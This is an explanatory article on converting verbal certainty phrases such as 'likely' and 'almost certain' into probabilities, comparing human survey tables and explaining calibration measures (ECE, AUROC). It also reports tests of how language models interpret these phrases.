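# Certainty phrases and numbers in language models: conversion, and consistency between open and multiple-choice formats

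## What certainty phrases mean to people, and what is being measured in models

Answers from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, often contain certainty phrases, which are words such as "almost certain", "likely" and "possible" that express a degree of confidence. Psychologists, statisticians and intelligence agencies have studied for decades what numbers people have in mind when they use these phrases. Researchers who test whether a model is as reliable as its words suggest also have to turn the phrases into numbers. They give each phrase a number between 0 and 1, called its phrase value, and compare it with how often the model is right when it uses that phrase.

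Whether a model counts as overconfident when it says "almost certain" depends on the probability the evaluator assigns to the phrase before looking at the answers. Suppose a model says it is almost certain that the Suez Canal opened in 1869. It gives a thousand answers with that phrase, and 900 are right. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) set "almost certain" at 93 percent for American intelligence analysts, and by that standard the model is slightly overconfident. If the evaluator takes the phrase to mean 85 percent, the same model is underconfident.

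### Three tasks

In interpretation, a model goes from a phrase to a number, as a listener does. For example, it reads "rain is likely" in a forecast and says what percentage the forecaster meant. Whether it rains doesn't affect the right answer. In production, the model goes from a number to a phrase. For example, it is told that an urn holds 70 red balls and 30 blue ones, and describes in words the chance of drawing a red one. Stated certainty is what the model says, in words or numbers, about how likely its own answer is to be right, when no one has given it that probability.

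*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on how models put uncertainty into words, makes a related distinction. Words can communicate an estimate from a separate method, or the model can form the estimate and communicate it in one step. Stated certainty is usually the one-step case, so the model may estimate poorly, or it may estimate well but choose unusual words for the estimate. Either fault could explain why a model's "likely" answers turn out right 95 times in 100.

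Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989), asked people what range of numbers suited each phrase (interpretation) and which phrases suited each multiple of 5 percent from 5 to 95 (production). The two methods gave highly consistent results. Whether a model is also consistent has to be tested, and a good score on one task is weak evidence about the others until the model has been tested on all of them.

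### Two senses of "multiple-choice"

In this field, "multiple-choice" can mean that a model picks its certainty from a list or that it picks its answer from one. In the phrase list format, an evaluator asks an ordinary question and the model picks its certainty from a list such as "almost certain, likely, about even, unlikely". In the open format, the model states its certainty in its own words or as a number of its choice. A multiple-choice question lists possible answers, such as 1859, 1869, 1879 and 1889 for the year a canal opened, but the model can still state its certainty in its own words.

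A model may be given a list of certainty phrases to choose from, a list of possible answers, or both. A phrase list limits the words the model can use to express certainty but doesn't change the question. A list of four answers makes the question multiple-choice and gives a blind guess a one in four chance of being right. Comparisons between the open and phrase list formats are in "Choosing certainty from a list instead of stating it freely", and those between open and multiple-choice questions are in "When the question itself is multiple-choice".

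### Kent's scale

Kent became interested in the matter after his office at the CIA issued an estimate in March 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was surprised, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the members of his own board, who had all agreed to the wording, and their figures ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

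He and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table. Their first version started from eleven phrases and assigned odds to each, but they dropped it because the distinctions were finer than the intelligence could justify. The second started from the numbers and had five steps between certainty and impossibility.

| Phrase | Percent | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93 | 6 |
| Probable | 75 | 12 |
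| Chances about even | 50 | 10 |
| Probably not | 30 | 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7 | 5 |

This is a rule about what analysts ought to mean, and Kent did not derive it from a survey. He also applied it with some slack. In his example of a photographed airfield, he uses "almost certainly" when the evidence goes about 90 percent of the way to the conclusion, and he explains "unlikely", his synonym for "probably not", as a chance of about one in four. The bands also leave gaps, which are noticeable only when converting numbers to phrases. An analyst who puts an event at 15 percent has no phrase for it, since "almost certainly not" ends at 12 and "probably not" begins at 20.

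Kent assigned no odds to "possible" in this scheme. He wanted to reserve it for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose likelihood nobody can estimate. He also wanted analysts to stop modifying it in phrases such as "serious possibility." Colleagues he called the "poets" resisted, and the scheme did not prevail.

David Wark, who had consulted Kent, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. They gave each of 41 expressions a number from 0 to 100, in steps of ten. The most common answer for "almost certainly" was 90, and 99 percent of the analysts answered within ten points of it. The most common answer for "possibly" was 50, but only 53 percent came that close. Agreement on "serious possibility" was slightly lower, and the analysts' answers had two separate peaks. The policy officers, who read such estimates,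 consistently gave lower numbers than the analysts, who write them.

### Averages agree, individuals differ

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) is still the widest synthesis of such surveys. It compiles the average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies, whose participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, even though the instructions and the form of the question differed. The paper also offers a rule of thumb that "very" halves the distance to the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70 percent, "very likely" should mean about 85. People read words at the ends of the scale less absolutely than dictionaries define them. "Certain", for example, averaged 95 percent, two points above Kent's figure for "almost certain".

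"Possible" was the exception, with distinctly different meanings for different people. Spedden and Ryan (1992), in *Probabilistic Connotations of Carcinogen Hazard Classifications*, report that the studies' averages and medians lie between 62 and 80 percent for "probable" and between 27 and 55 percent for "possible". In their own survey, they asked 76 graduate students to rate a chemical that scientists had classed as a "possible" human carcinogen. The mean answer was 43 percent, but only three students gave a figure between 31 and 49. About a third said 50, and the rest of the answers varied widely. Assigning "possible" a value of 0.43 would therefore match the group's mean but misrepresent nearly every student's answer.

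People also assign a range of probabilities to phrases with a clearer meaning. Collins's *How likely is “likely”?* describes a survey of 1,700 people in which 90 percent of the answers for "likely" fell between 55 and 90 percent, and 90 percent of those for "real possibility" fell between 20 and 80 percent.

The largest open collection of such readings comes from an online quiz that drew over 5,000 people and produced more than 150,000 judgements, as Adam Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* (2026). Participants gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. They also saw pairs of phrases, ten each according to R for Data Science (2026), and chose the phrase in each pair that conveyed the higher probability. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, counts 98,306 percentages, which is 19 each from 5,174 people. Participants chose to take the quiz, so they are not a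 random sample of any population. Still, the differences between groups were small, with Americans' estimates about 1.03 times those of Britons.

The percentages people gave for "realistic possibility" varied the most of the 19 phrases, although British intelligence assessments officially use it to mean a 40 to 50 percent chance. When people compared two phrases from the middle of the scale, such as "could happen" and "might happen", they split almost evenly over which was more likely, but nobody put "almost no chance" above "will happen". More than half of the percentages were multiples of ten and almost a third ended in a five, so the numbers are coarse too.

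It is less clear how much of this variation reflects stable differences between people. In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen cite older work in which a person's readings stay fairly stable over time and the order of the phrases is consistent. But some of Kucharski's participants ranked two phrases one way and then gave them percentages in the opposite order, and some reversed their choice when they saw the same pair again with the phrases swapped. For phrases that are close in meaning, part of the spread is probably noise in each person's own judgments.

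### Official tables and their readers

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested whether publishing a table of definitions can settle what certainty phrases mean to readers. It used the official scale of the American intelligence agencies, under which "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent and "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. Each of 924 members of the public read eight statements from real intelligence reports and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of what the writers meant. One group saw only the phrase, a second could click a link to the table, a third could hover over the phrase to see its range, and a fourth read the range in brackets beside the phrase.

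The score was the overlap between the participant's range and the official one, as a share of the whole span they cover together. If a reader gives 1 to 15 percent for "very unlikely" and the official range is 5 to 20, the overlap is ten points, the whole span is nineteen, and the score is 53 percent. With no table, the average score was 32 percent. A link to the table raised it to 39 percent, hovering to 40, and brackets to 66. Only 47 percent of the people who had the link clicked it, and those who did looked up about two of the eight statements. Even the readers who opened the table scored just 44 percent, so not opening it explains only part of the low scores.

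Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, point out that this measure lowers the scores of readers who give narrow ranges. A reader who takes "even chance" to mean 45 to 55 percent, when the official range is 40 to 60, scores only 50, even though the reader's whole range falls inside the official one. When they rescored the same data without that penalty, agreement rose throughout, but brackets kept their advantage. A simpler count by Wintle and colleagues also gives higher agreement. Best estimates fell inside the official range 59 percent of the time with no table and 82 percent with brackets. In their own experiment, with 1,202 people and NATO's scale, Mandel and Irwin found that numbers alone did as well as numbers and words together.

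People disagreed more about phrases with negative wording. With the groups pooled, the standard deviation of best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" and 13 for "likely" and "very likely". A fixed table, in which a researcher assigns each phrase a single number in advance, does not show that people agree much less on "unlikely" than on "likely".

### Context and base rates

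How people read a phrase also depends on the event it describes. Ulmer and colleagues review experiments in which people read the same phrase as a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. Severity has an effect even when events have the same base rate, meaning they are equally common in general. People took "possible" to mean a higher probability when the condition was deafness than when it was insomnia. Wintle and colleagues cite work finding that weather forecasters, who are trained to link particular numbers with particular phrases, still vary as much as anyone else when the context changes.

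Some surveys find smaller effects of context. Mosteller and Youtz describe them as mild, and in Wark's survey the most common reading of a phrase inside a sentence stayed within ten points of its reading alone. But Wark used only one sentence for each phrase and, unlike the experiments, did not deliberately vary the base rate or the stakes. It is safer to conclude that a single value per phrase works for an average over mixed topics but may fail on a set of questions that are all about rare events or all about dangerous ones.

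### The measures

Once every answer has a number, evaluators check whether the numbers match how often the answers are correct, and whether correct answers get higher numbers than incorrect ones.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated certainty and the share of its answers that are right at that level. If a calibrated model states a certainty of 0.45 for each of its answers, on average 45 of every 100 are right.

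Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the mismatch to one figure. The evaluator groups the answers by stated certainty, takes the gap in each group between the stated value and the share that is right, and averages the gaps, so that a group with more answers counts for more:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − stated value|

Take 100 invented answers from a model that must always give its best guess, and use Kent's phrase values.

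| Phrase | Value | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.93 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.052 |
| Probable | 0.75 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Chances about even | 0.50 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Probably not | 0.30 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Almost certainly not | 0.07 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.085, so the probabilities assigned to the model's phrases differ from the observed frequencies by 8.5 percentage points on average. A perfect score is zero. Replacing 0.93 with 0.90, the most common answer in Wark's survey, lowers the ECE to 0.073 even though the model's answers are the same. ECE also ignores direction, so this model's overconfidence when it says "almost certain" and its underconfidence when it says "probably not" both count as error. When a model states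 percentages, the evaluator usually groups neighbouring values into bins first, and the choice of bins can change the result slightly.

Discrimination is how well stated certainty separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher stated certainty than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The 60 right and 40 wrong answers in the table make 2,400 right-wrong pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. It stays at 0.75 whether "almost certain" is worth 0.93 or 0.90, because AUROC depends only on the order of the phrases.

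A model can do well on one measure and fail on the other. If this model had said "60 percent" after each of its 100 answers, its ECE would be zero, because 60 of them are right. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and its stated certainty would not help anyone decide which answers to check.

Spearman rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree. Researchers can use it to compare a model's ranking of phrases with people's, or stated certainty with accuracy. The evaluator replaces each value with its rank and correlates the ranks. The result is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. In the table, the shares of right answers are in the same order as the phrase values, so the Spearman correlation is 1 even though the ECE is not zero. With only five phrases, swapping two neighbours is enough to lower the correlation to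 0.9. Whether such a swap matters depends on the phrases. Reagan and colleagues found "likely" and "probable" to be numerically synonymous, so a person would not notice an error if a model swapped them.

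## Converting a phrase into a score with a fixed table

A fixed table lets an evaluator turn an answer into a number without asking the model for one or running the model again. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other common conversions: learning phrase values from a small calibration set, and having another language model read the phrase in context and infer a score.

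In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled a large table called UM-Lookup from older surveys of people. "UM" stands for "uncertainty marker", their name for a certainty phrase. The table has 115 entries, from "impossible" at 0 to "definite" at 0.990.

### From answer to score

The evaluator finds the certainty phrases in an answer, normalises their wording, looks up their values, combines the values into one number, and compares that number with whether the answer is right. These steps are easy for an invented answer such as "I'm fairly confident the canal opened in 1869", but harder for real answers. The invented answer contains only one certainty phrase, which UM-Lookup lists at 0.760, so there are no values to combine, and the answer is either right or wrong.

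Duan and colleagues prompted the model for a conversational answer, a list of the certainty phrases in it, and a short final answer, and they suggested phrases from the table. Some of the phrases they collected do not express any degree of certainty, such as "because" and "quite similar" from GPT-4o on science questions and "increased risk" from GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical ones. Other phrases only look like stated certainty. One medical question asked for the "most likely" cause of a patient's symptoms, and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered incorrectly that the condition was "most likely" caused by an autoimmune reaction. UM-Lookup scores "most likely" at 0.850, but the most likely of several causes can have a probability of 0.4, and the model may have only repeated the question's wording.

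Normalising means ignoring differences in wording that don't matter, so that "I'm confident" matches the entry "confident". If the evaluator ignores too much, "fairly confident" also becomes "confident" and its score rises from 0.760 to 0.900. Negation causes larger errors. A simple text search finds "certain" inside "not certain" and returns 0.962, when the entry for "not certain" is 0.400. Subtracting the score for "certain" from 1 is also wrong, because it gives 0.038. Negated phrases need their own entries, which are less precise, according to earlier work that *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites.

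Partial matching may have affected a published result. Duan and colleagues compare GPT-4o with people on eleven phrases and give "can" a human value of 0.570. The table has no entry for "can", but it lists both "one can expect" and "I can't say for sure, but I think it's" at 0.570.

Only nine of the 23 phrases that Duan and colleagues list for GPT-4o on the science questions appear word for word in the UM-Lookup table. The table lacks "pretty sure" and "quite certain", as well as "might" and "probably", which the paper uses as its examples of uncertainty markers. An evaluator can drop a missing phrase or use the value of a similar one, but the score depends on which one. "Highly likely", also missing, could take 0.898 from "highly probable" or 0.853 from "very likely". An answer with no certainty phrase has no value, so the evaluator has to decide whether to leave it out or treat it as fully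 certain.

To combine several phrases, Duan and colleagues average them:

value of the answer = (sum of its phrase values) ÷ (number of phrases)

They report uncertainty, which is 1 minus this value. DeepSeek-V3.1's medical answer also contained "fairly confident", so its value is the average, (0.760 + 0.850) ÷ 2 = 0.805. They justify averaging with older psychological work in which listeners settled on a middle probability when a statement contained several phrases. Readers can roughly check this method against UM-Lookup, because some of its entries combine phrases that also have their own entries.

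| Combined entry | Its value | Parts | Average of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have no doubt, I mean I'm sure it's | 0.810 | no doubt 0.870, sure 0.830 | 0.850 |
| I'm guessing, but I would say it's | 0.450 | I guess it's 0.530, I would say it's 0.640 | 0.585 |
| I'm not sure, but it may be | 0.530 | not sure 0.420, may 0.495 | 0.458 |
| I'm not certain, but it could be | 0.560 | not certain 0.400, could be 0.470 | 0.435 |

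Averaging the parts' scores is close in the top row and off by more than 0.12 in two others, too high in one and too low in the other. In the bottom two rows, people read the combination as more certain than either part, which no average can reproduce. Some of that difference may arise because parts were rated in different surveys.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, object to word-by-word conversion for this reason and because readers differ. They give a whole statement a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α ÷ (α + β), and a larger sum α + β means that readers agree more. Beta(7, 3) and Beta(70, 30) both have a mean of 0.7, so a table would store 0.7 for both, although their standard deviations are about 14 and 5 points. The readers who rated their list of phrases were language models,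 so the curves describe agreement between models, not people.

A phrase may also apply to only part of an answer. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo2 13B, a small open model, who directed the film *Anything Else*, telling it to hedge if unsure. It named Woody Allen and added that it was uncertain whether he was the sole director. UM-Lookup assigns "uncertain" a value of 0.356, so a lookup would give the whole answer a low value even though the model stated the main claim without a hedge. In their evaluation, Eikema and colleagues split each response into assertions and judge the certainty of each one. At least 98 percent of their short answers contained a single assertion, so the problem mostly affects longer texts.

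Hedges can also confuse the check for correctness. Eikema and colleagues removed them before testing whether two answers contradicted each other, because a model can wrongly classify "almost impossible" as a contradiction. To measure accuracy, they counted an answer as right if it contained the correct name. By that rule, "It is almost impossible that Woody Allen directed it" is a right answer with very low stated certainty, though most readers would take it as a denial.

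Refusals need a separate rule, because an evaluator who looked up "don't know" in UM-Lookup would find 0.430 and treat a refusal as an answer with a fair chance of being right. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) give refusals a certainty of 0 when computing AUROC and leave them out when computing ECE.

Despite these problems, the scores contain some information about whether an answer is right. Duan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 with UM-Lookup, and AUROC was above 0.5 in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its AUROC there was 0.41, which means wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones.

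### How UM-Lookup pools its surveys

The surveys behind UM-Lookup recorded people's readings in different forms, so Duan and colleagues first converted everything to a scale from 0 to 1. Lichtenstein and Newman's 1967 survey reported mean probabilities, which they kept unchanged, with "likely" at 0.72. Beyth-Marom's 1982 survey reported ranges, so they used the midpoint of the range covering the middle half of the answers. For "likely", that range was 0.55 to 0.85, which gave 0.70. Wesson and Pulford's 2009 study used a 1-to-7 rating scale, or Likert scale, which Duan and colleagues rescaled evenly to 0 to 1, so a rating of 4 became 0.5. They also drew on a 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues, which pooled earlier studies.

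They then averaged the converted values, weighting them "by study prominence and term frequency where applicable". Prominence is a matter of judgement, so another team could get different numbers from the same surveys. "Likely" received a score of 0.655, below both of the values just given, so the remaining data must have lowered the average. Each entry is based on an average of 336 ratings, but the number ranges from 27 to 2,663.

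Pooling surveys can put phrases in an order that no single survey would produce. "Absolutely certain" is valued at 0.920, below "certain" at 0.962 and equal to "almost certain". Its value comes from 96 ratings, while "certain" has 905 and "almost certain" has 782. The other entries with exactly 96 ratings are mostly conversational, such as "I know for a fact that it's", which suggests that they all come from Wesson and Pulford's seven-point scale. On that scale, a rating of 6 instead of 7 counts as 0.83, whereas someone who gives a probability can say 0.99. A few cautious raters can therefore pull a very strong phrase below a weaker one from another survey. Among the entries with 96 ratings, the order is sensible, with "absolutely certain" at the top.

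Other entries have similar problems. "Quite likely" is above "likely", as one would expect, but "quite probable" (0.600) is below "probable" (0.682). "Almost impossible" (0.080) is below "not possible" (0.100). "Possible" appears at 0.464 and again at 0.520 as "Possible (again?)", apparently a repeated survey item that was never merged with the original.

### The Fagen-Ulmschneider survey

Many evaluators use a smaller table from one survey, which has no pooling problem. For *Perception of Probability Words*, Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider asked his social media contacts to put numbers on 17 phrases, and 123 people replied, mostly undergraduates. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) used the survey to score phrases that models chose from a list. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022), Sileo and Moens used the survey's median for each phrase as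 its consensus meaning. They took the values for "certain" (100 percent) and "impossible" (0 percent) from Kent, because the survey covered neither.

The table below gives the survey's medians and the range of the middle half of its answers, alongside the UM-Lookup values and the means Thimons calculated from Kucharski's quiz. A dash means the phrase has no entry.

| Phrase | Median | Middle half | UM-Lookup | Quiz mean |
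|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.95 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.920 | 0.940 |
| Highly likely | 0.90 | 0.80–0.95 | – | 0.853 |
| Very good chance | 0.80 | 0.75–0.90 | – | 0.792 |
| We believe | 0.75 | 0.65–0.85 | – | – |
| Likely | 0.70 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.655 | 0.726 |
| Probably | 0.70 | 0.60–0.75 | – | – |
| Probable | 0.70 | 0.60–0.75 | 0.682 | 0.714 |
| Better than even | 0.60 | 0.55–0.60 | 0.580 | 0.581 |
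| About even | 0.50 | 0.50–0.50 | – | 0.500 |
| Probably not | 0.25 | 0.15–0.30 | – | – |
| We doubt | 0.20 | 0.10–0.30 | – | – |
| Unlikely | 0.20 | 0.10–0.30 | 0.198 | 0.190 |
| Little chance | 0.10 | 0.05–0.15 | – | 0.117 |
| Chances are slight | 0.10 | 0.10–0.20 | – | 0.130 |
| Improbable | 0.10 | 0.05–0.225 | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| Highly unlikely | 0.05 | 0.05–0.10 | – | 0.092 |
| Almost no chance | 0.02 | 0.01–0.05 | – | 0.039 |

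The sources differ by at most about seven points on the phrases they share. UM-Lookup has nearly seven times as many phrases as the survey but includes only six of the survey's 17. Tao and colleagues argue that the survey has too few expressions to represent the variety of natural conversation.

The choice between mean and median can matter as much as the choice of survey, and medians are safer for phrases that some people misread. In the quiz, "highly likely" has a mean of 0.853 and a median of 0.90, and "highly unlikely" a mean of 0.092 and a median of 0.05. A few people probably misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". In *CAPphrase*, Kucharski gives this as an example of the errors he wanted to limit by removing answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's mean.

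### Spacing the labels evenly

An evaluator can also assign scores without a survey by ordering the labels and spacing them evenly from 0 to 1. With n labels, the k-th from the bottom gets (k − 1) ÷ (n − 1), so five labels get 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This assumes that each step up the list adds the same amount of certainty. Whether it does depends on the labels, as the UM-Lookup values for these two lists show.

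| Label | Even spacing | UM-Lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 1.00 | 0.853 |
| Likely | 0.75 | 0.655 |
| Possible | 0.50 | 0.464 |
| Unlikely | 0.25 | 0.198 |
| Very unlikely | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| | | |
| Certain | 1.00 | 0.962 |
| Almost certain | 0.67 | 0.920 |
| Reasonably certain | 0.33 | 0.800 |
| Not certain | 0.00 | 0.400 |

On the upper list, even spacing is off by nine points on average, mostly at the ends. Dividing the scale into five equal bands and using their midpoints (0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1) reduces the average error to five points. Even spacing does much worse on the lower list, where it scores "not certain" as a 0 percent chance of being right, although people read it as 40 percent, and puts "reasonably certain" 47 points too low. A model that was right in 80 percent of its "reasonably certain" answers would therefore look severely underconfident.

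Even spacing works better when the evaluator picks phrases that people already read as evenly spaced. Eikema and colleagues divided the scale into nine bands, most a tenth wide, and chose a phrase for each using Vogel's meta-analysis. The UM-Lookup values for six of those phrases fall inside their bands, and the other three fall outside by 0.02 or less. Some of this agreement is expected because UM-Lookup draws on the same meta-analysis.

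Tao and colleagues tested even spacing less directly. They trained a small model to read a sentence and output a certainty value, using machine-written sentences at five confidence levels labelled 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Its mean squared error against human ratings on a 100-point scale was 85.19, or a typical miss of about nine points. The same model trained on human ratings had an error of 50.68, or about seven points. The difference is modest, but 988 of the 1,622 test sentences came from the "moderate" level and only 75 came from the top and bottom levels, where even spacing assigns its most extreme values.

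### The same answers under two tables

Suppose a model marks 100 answers "almost certain" and 80 of them are right. UM-Lookup maps the phrase to 0.92, so the model is overconfident by 12 percentage points. With the Fagen-Ulmschneider median of 0.95, it is overconfident by 15.

The three-point difference in this example is smaller than the standard error, which is four points for a share of 80 percent with 100 answers. Collecting 10,000 answers would cut the standard error to 0.4 points but would not reduce the error from the choice of table, which would then be the larger of the two.

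Both tables give the same result here because 80 percent is far below either value. The results differ only for a model that is right between 92 and 95 percent of the time. The choice of table can also reverse a comparison between models. If one model is right in 92 percent of its "almost certain" answers and another in 95 percent, the first is perfectly calibrated under UM-Lookup, while the second is perfectly calibrated under the survey.

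### Results that survive a change of table

AUROC depends only on order, so it stays the same if a new table keeps the phrases in the same order, with the same ties. So do the Spearman correlation and the order in which a person would check answers, starting with the least certain. ECE and the size of any overconfidence do change. A low AUROC therefore can't result from values that are all somewhat too high or too low. To raise GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.41 on the mathematics problems, Duan and colleagues had to fit new values to the model's own accuracy, which can change the order of the phrases.

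Published tables mostly agree on the order of phrases that are far apart in meaning. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) reports that 94 people's readings of 14 phrases followed an order consistent with earlier studies. The tables agree less on near-synonyms. "Probable" is above "likely" in UM-Lookup, below it in the quiz means, and tied with it in the Fagen-Ulmschneider survey. In an invented example where 70 of 100 answers marked "likely" and 60 of 100 marked "probable" are right, the AUROC is 0.445 with UM-Lookup, 0.5 with the survey and 0.555 with the quiz means. A study that uses both words can avoid this discrepancy by giving them the same value.

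When an answer's score is the average of its phrases' values, changing those values can also change how answers rank, even if the phrases stay in the same order. In UM-Lookup, an answer with both "almost certain" and "possible" averages (0.920 + 0.464) ÷ 2 = 0.692, just above an answer with only "probable" at 0.682. If "probable" rises to 0.70, its value in the Fagen-Ulmschneider survey, the second answer ranks higher, although the order of the three phrases hasn't changed. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring each answer by its lowest phrase value, because the lowest phrase is the same in every table with that order.

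## How models read a phrase as a number

An evaluator can get a phrase's value by asking a language model what probability the phrase conveys, instead of looking it up in a fixed table. This makes sense only if models read certainty phrases roughly as people do. The same skill matters whenever a model reports someone else's uncertainty, such as when summarising a paper that calls a side effect "unlikely". Recent models read phrases well when the phrases appear on their own. In tests from 2024, models did worse when the phrase came with a claim that was true or false according to their prior knowledge.

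### Phrases on their own

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic gave 19 models eleven phrases, one at a time and without a surrounding sentence. The phrases were "impossible", "very unlikely", "unlikely", "improbable", "possible", "even chance", "probable", "likely", "very likely", "almost certain" and "certain". Eleven of the models came from OpenAI, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5. The others were Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5, two sizes of Google's Gemma 4, and three small open models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 14B).

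Each model answered ten times per phrase in each of two conditions. It gave only a whole number from 0 to 100 in one condition, and also wrote three or four sentences of explanation in the other. Both prompts defined 0 as "will definitely not happen", 50 as a coin flip and 100 as "will definitely happen". Petridis and colleagues included these definitions because some models had reversed the scale in early trials. They compared the results with the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled.

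The models' average numbers put the phrases in the same order as people's. The models gave "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly the same numbers as people did, with hardly any variation between models. But these three were easy, because the prompt defined 0, 50 and 100 with close paraphrases of them. The other eight phrases are a better test, and the models tended to read them as somewhat more probable than people do.

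The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and about 37 among people. The models also disagreed with each other most about this word. However, 37 is a poor target because Petridis and colleagues describe people's readings of "possible" as split between answers near zero and answers near fifty, and some surveys put the average or median as high as 55. The models' average is therefore above the benchmark they chose, but ordinary given the other evidence about people.

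They also checked whether the numbers for opposite phrases sum to 100, as 80 for "likely" and 20 for "unlikely" do. People's averages sum to less than 100 for all four pairs in the list, and the models' averages fall short by less.

| Pair | Models' sum | People's sum | Standard deviation across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible + certain | 99.9 | 98 | 1.2 |
| Very unlikely + very likely | 95.7 | 93 | 2.9 |
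| Improbable + probable | 91.3 | 84 | 6.9 |
| Unlikely + likely | 95.7 | 85 | 5.4 |

The higher sums follow from the upward shift, because a model that assigns too high a number to both words of a pair also gets a higher total. They aren't evidence that models understand the words better than people do. For "unlikely" and "likely", the models' total is 10.7 points above people's, or about five points per word. For the "very" pair, it is less than three points above, or about one and a half per word.

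How far models and people differ here also depends on the survey. In UM-Lookup, "very unlikely" and "very likely" sum to 96.9, which is closer to 100 than the models' total. "Unlikely" and "likely" sum to 85.3 in UM-Lookup but to 91.6 in the means from Kucharski's quiz. Only "improbable" and "probable" have a similar total in all four human sources, between 80 and 85, so the difference between models and people is most reliable for that pair. The type of average also matters. In the survey for *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, people's most common answers for "very likely" and "very unlikely" summed to exactly 100.

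When the models gave only a number, they rated both positive phrases and negative ones, such as "unlikely" and "improbable", clearly higher than people do. The upward shift was on average 2.1 points larger for the negative phrases, with a p-value of 0.05, so a difference at least this large would appear about one time in twenty if there were no real difference. The median difference was only 0.9 points, so a few models account for much of the average. Qwen 14B and Llama 3 8B were furthest from people on "unlikely" and "improbable". A rank-based test gave a p-value of 0.067, and the difference was no longer significant when the models explained their answers. Petridis and colleagues call the difference suggestive and point out that 19 models are too few to detect a small effect reliably.

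They warn that when a model describes side effects as "unlikely", a patient may assume a lower risk than the model attaches to that word. That would follow if the model attaches the same numbers to phrases when it writes them as when it reads them. Reading tests can't establish this. Petridis and colleagues ran a separate round-trip test in which models convert a number to a phrase and back.

### When models explain their numbers

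When models explained their numbers, most of them varied less across their ten answers to a phrase. The effect was clearest for "very unlikely", where every model that had varied noticeably with a number alone became more consistent. But the models differed more from each other, and they still read the phrases as more probable than people do. Qwen 14B and Llama 3 8B moved further from people's readings of "possible" and "probable". An evaluator therefore can't assume that another model, or a person, would agree with one model's readings because all ten are nearly identical.

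In 13 of the 19 models, the gap between the shifts for negative and positive phrases shrank when the model explained itself. This result has stronger support than the 2.1-point average (p = 0.006) because the test compares each model with itself, which removes the large differences between models.

In two cases the explanations showed that a model had misunderstood the task. GPT-5.4 nano, a small, cheap model, applied the scale inconsistently to "impossible". Some of its answers were correctly close to zero, but in others it chose 50 percent because it had no further context, and in at least one it reversed the scale and answered 90. The prompt included definitions to prevent this kind of reversal, but the problem returned when the model had to explain its answers.

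When asked to convert "certain" or "almost certain" to a number, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, sometimes estimated how often the text of the prompt, including its quotation marks, would occur in ordinary writing. In one explanation, it concluded that such a sequence of words was very rare and gave a probability of 1 percent, without considering what the phrase meant.

A single outlying answer can badly distort an average of ten. If a model reads "almost certain" as 95 nine times and as 1 once, the mean is 85.6, which is lower than the figure for "highly likely" in the Fagen-Ulmschneider survey. The median is still 95, so medians are safer, as they are in surveys of people. An evaluator should also read some of the model's explanations.

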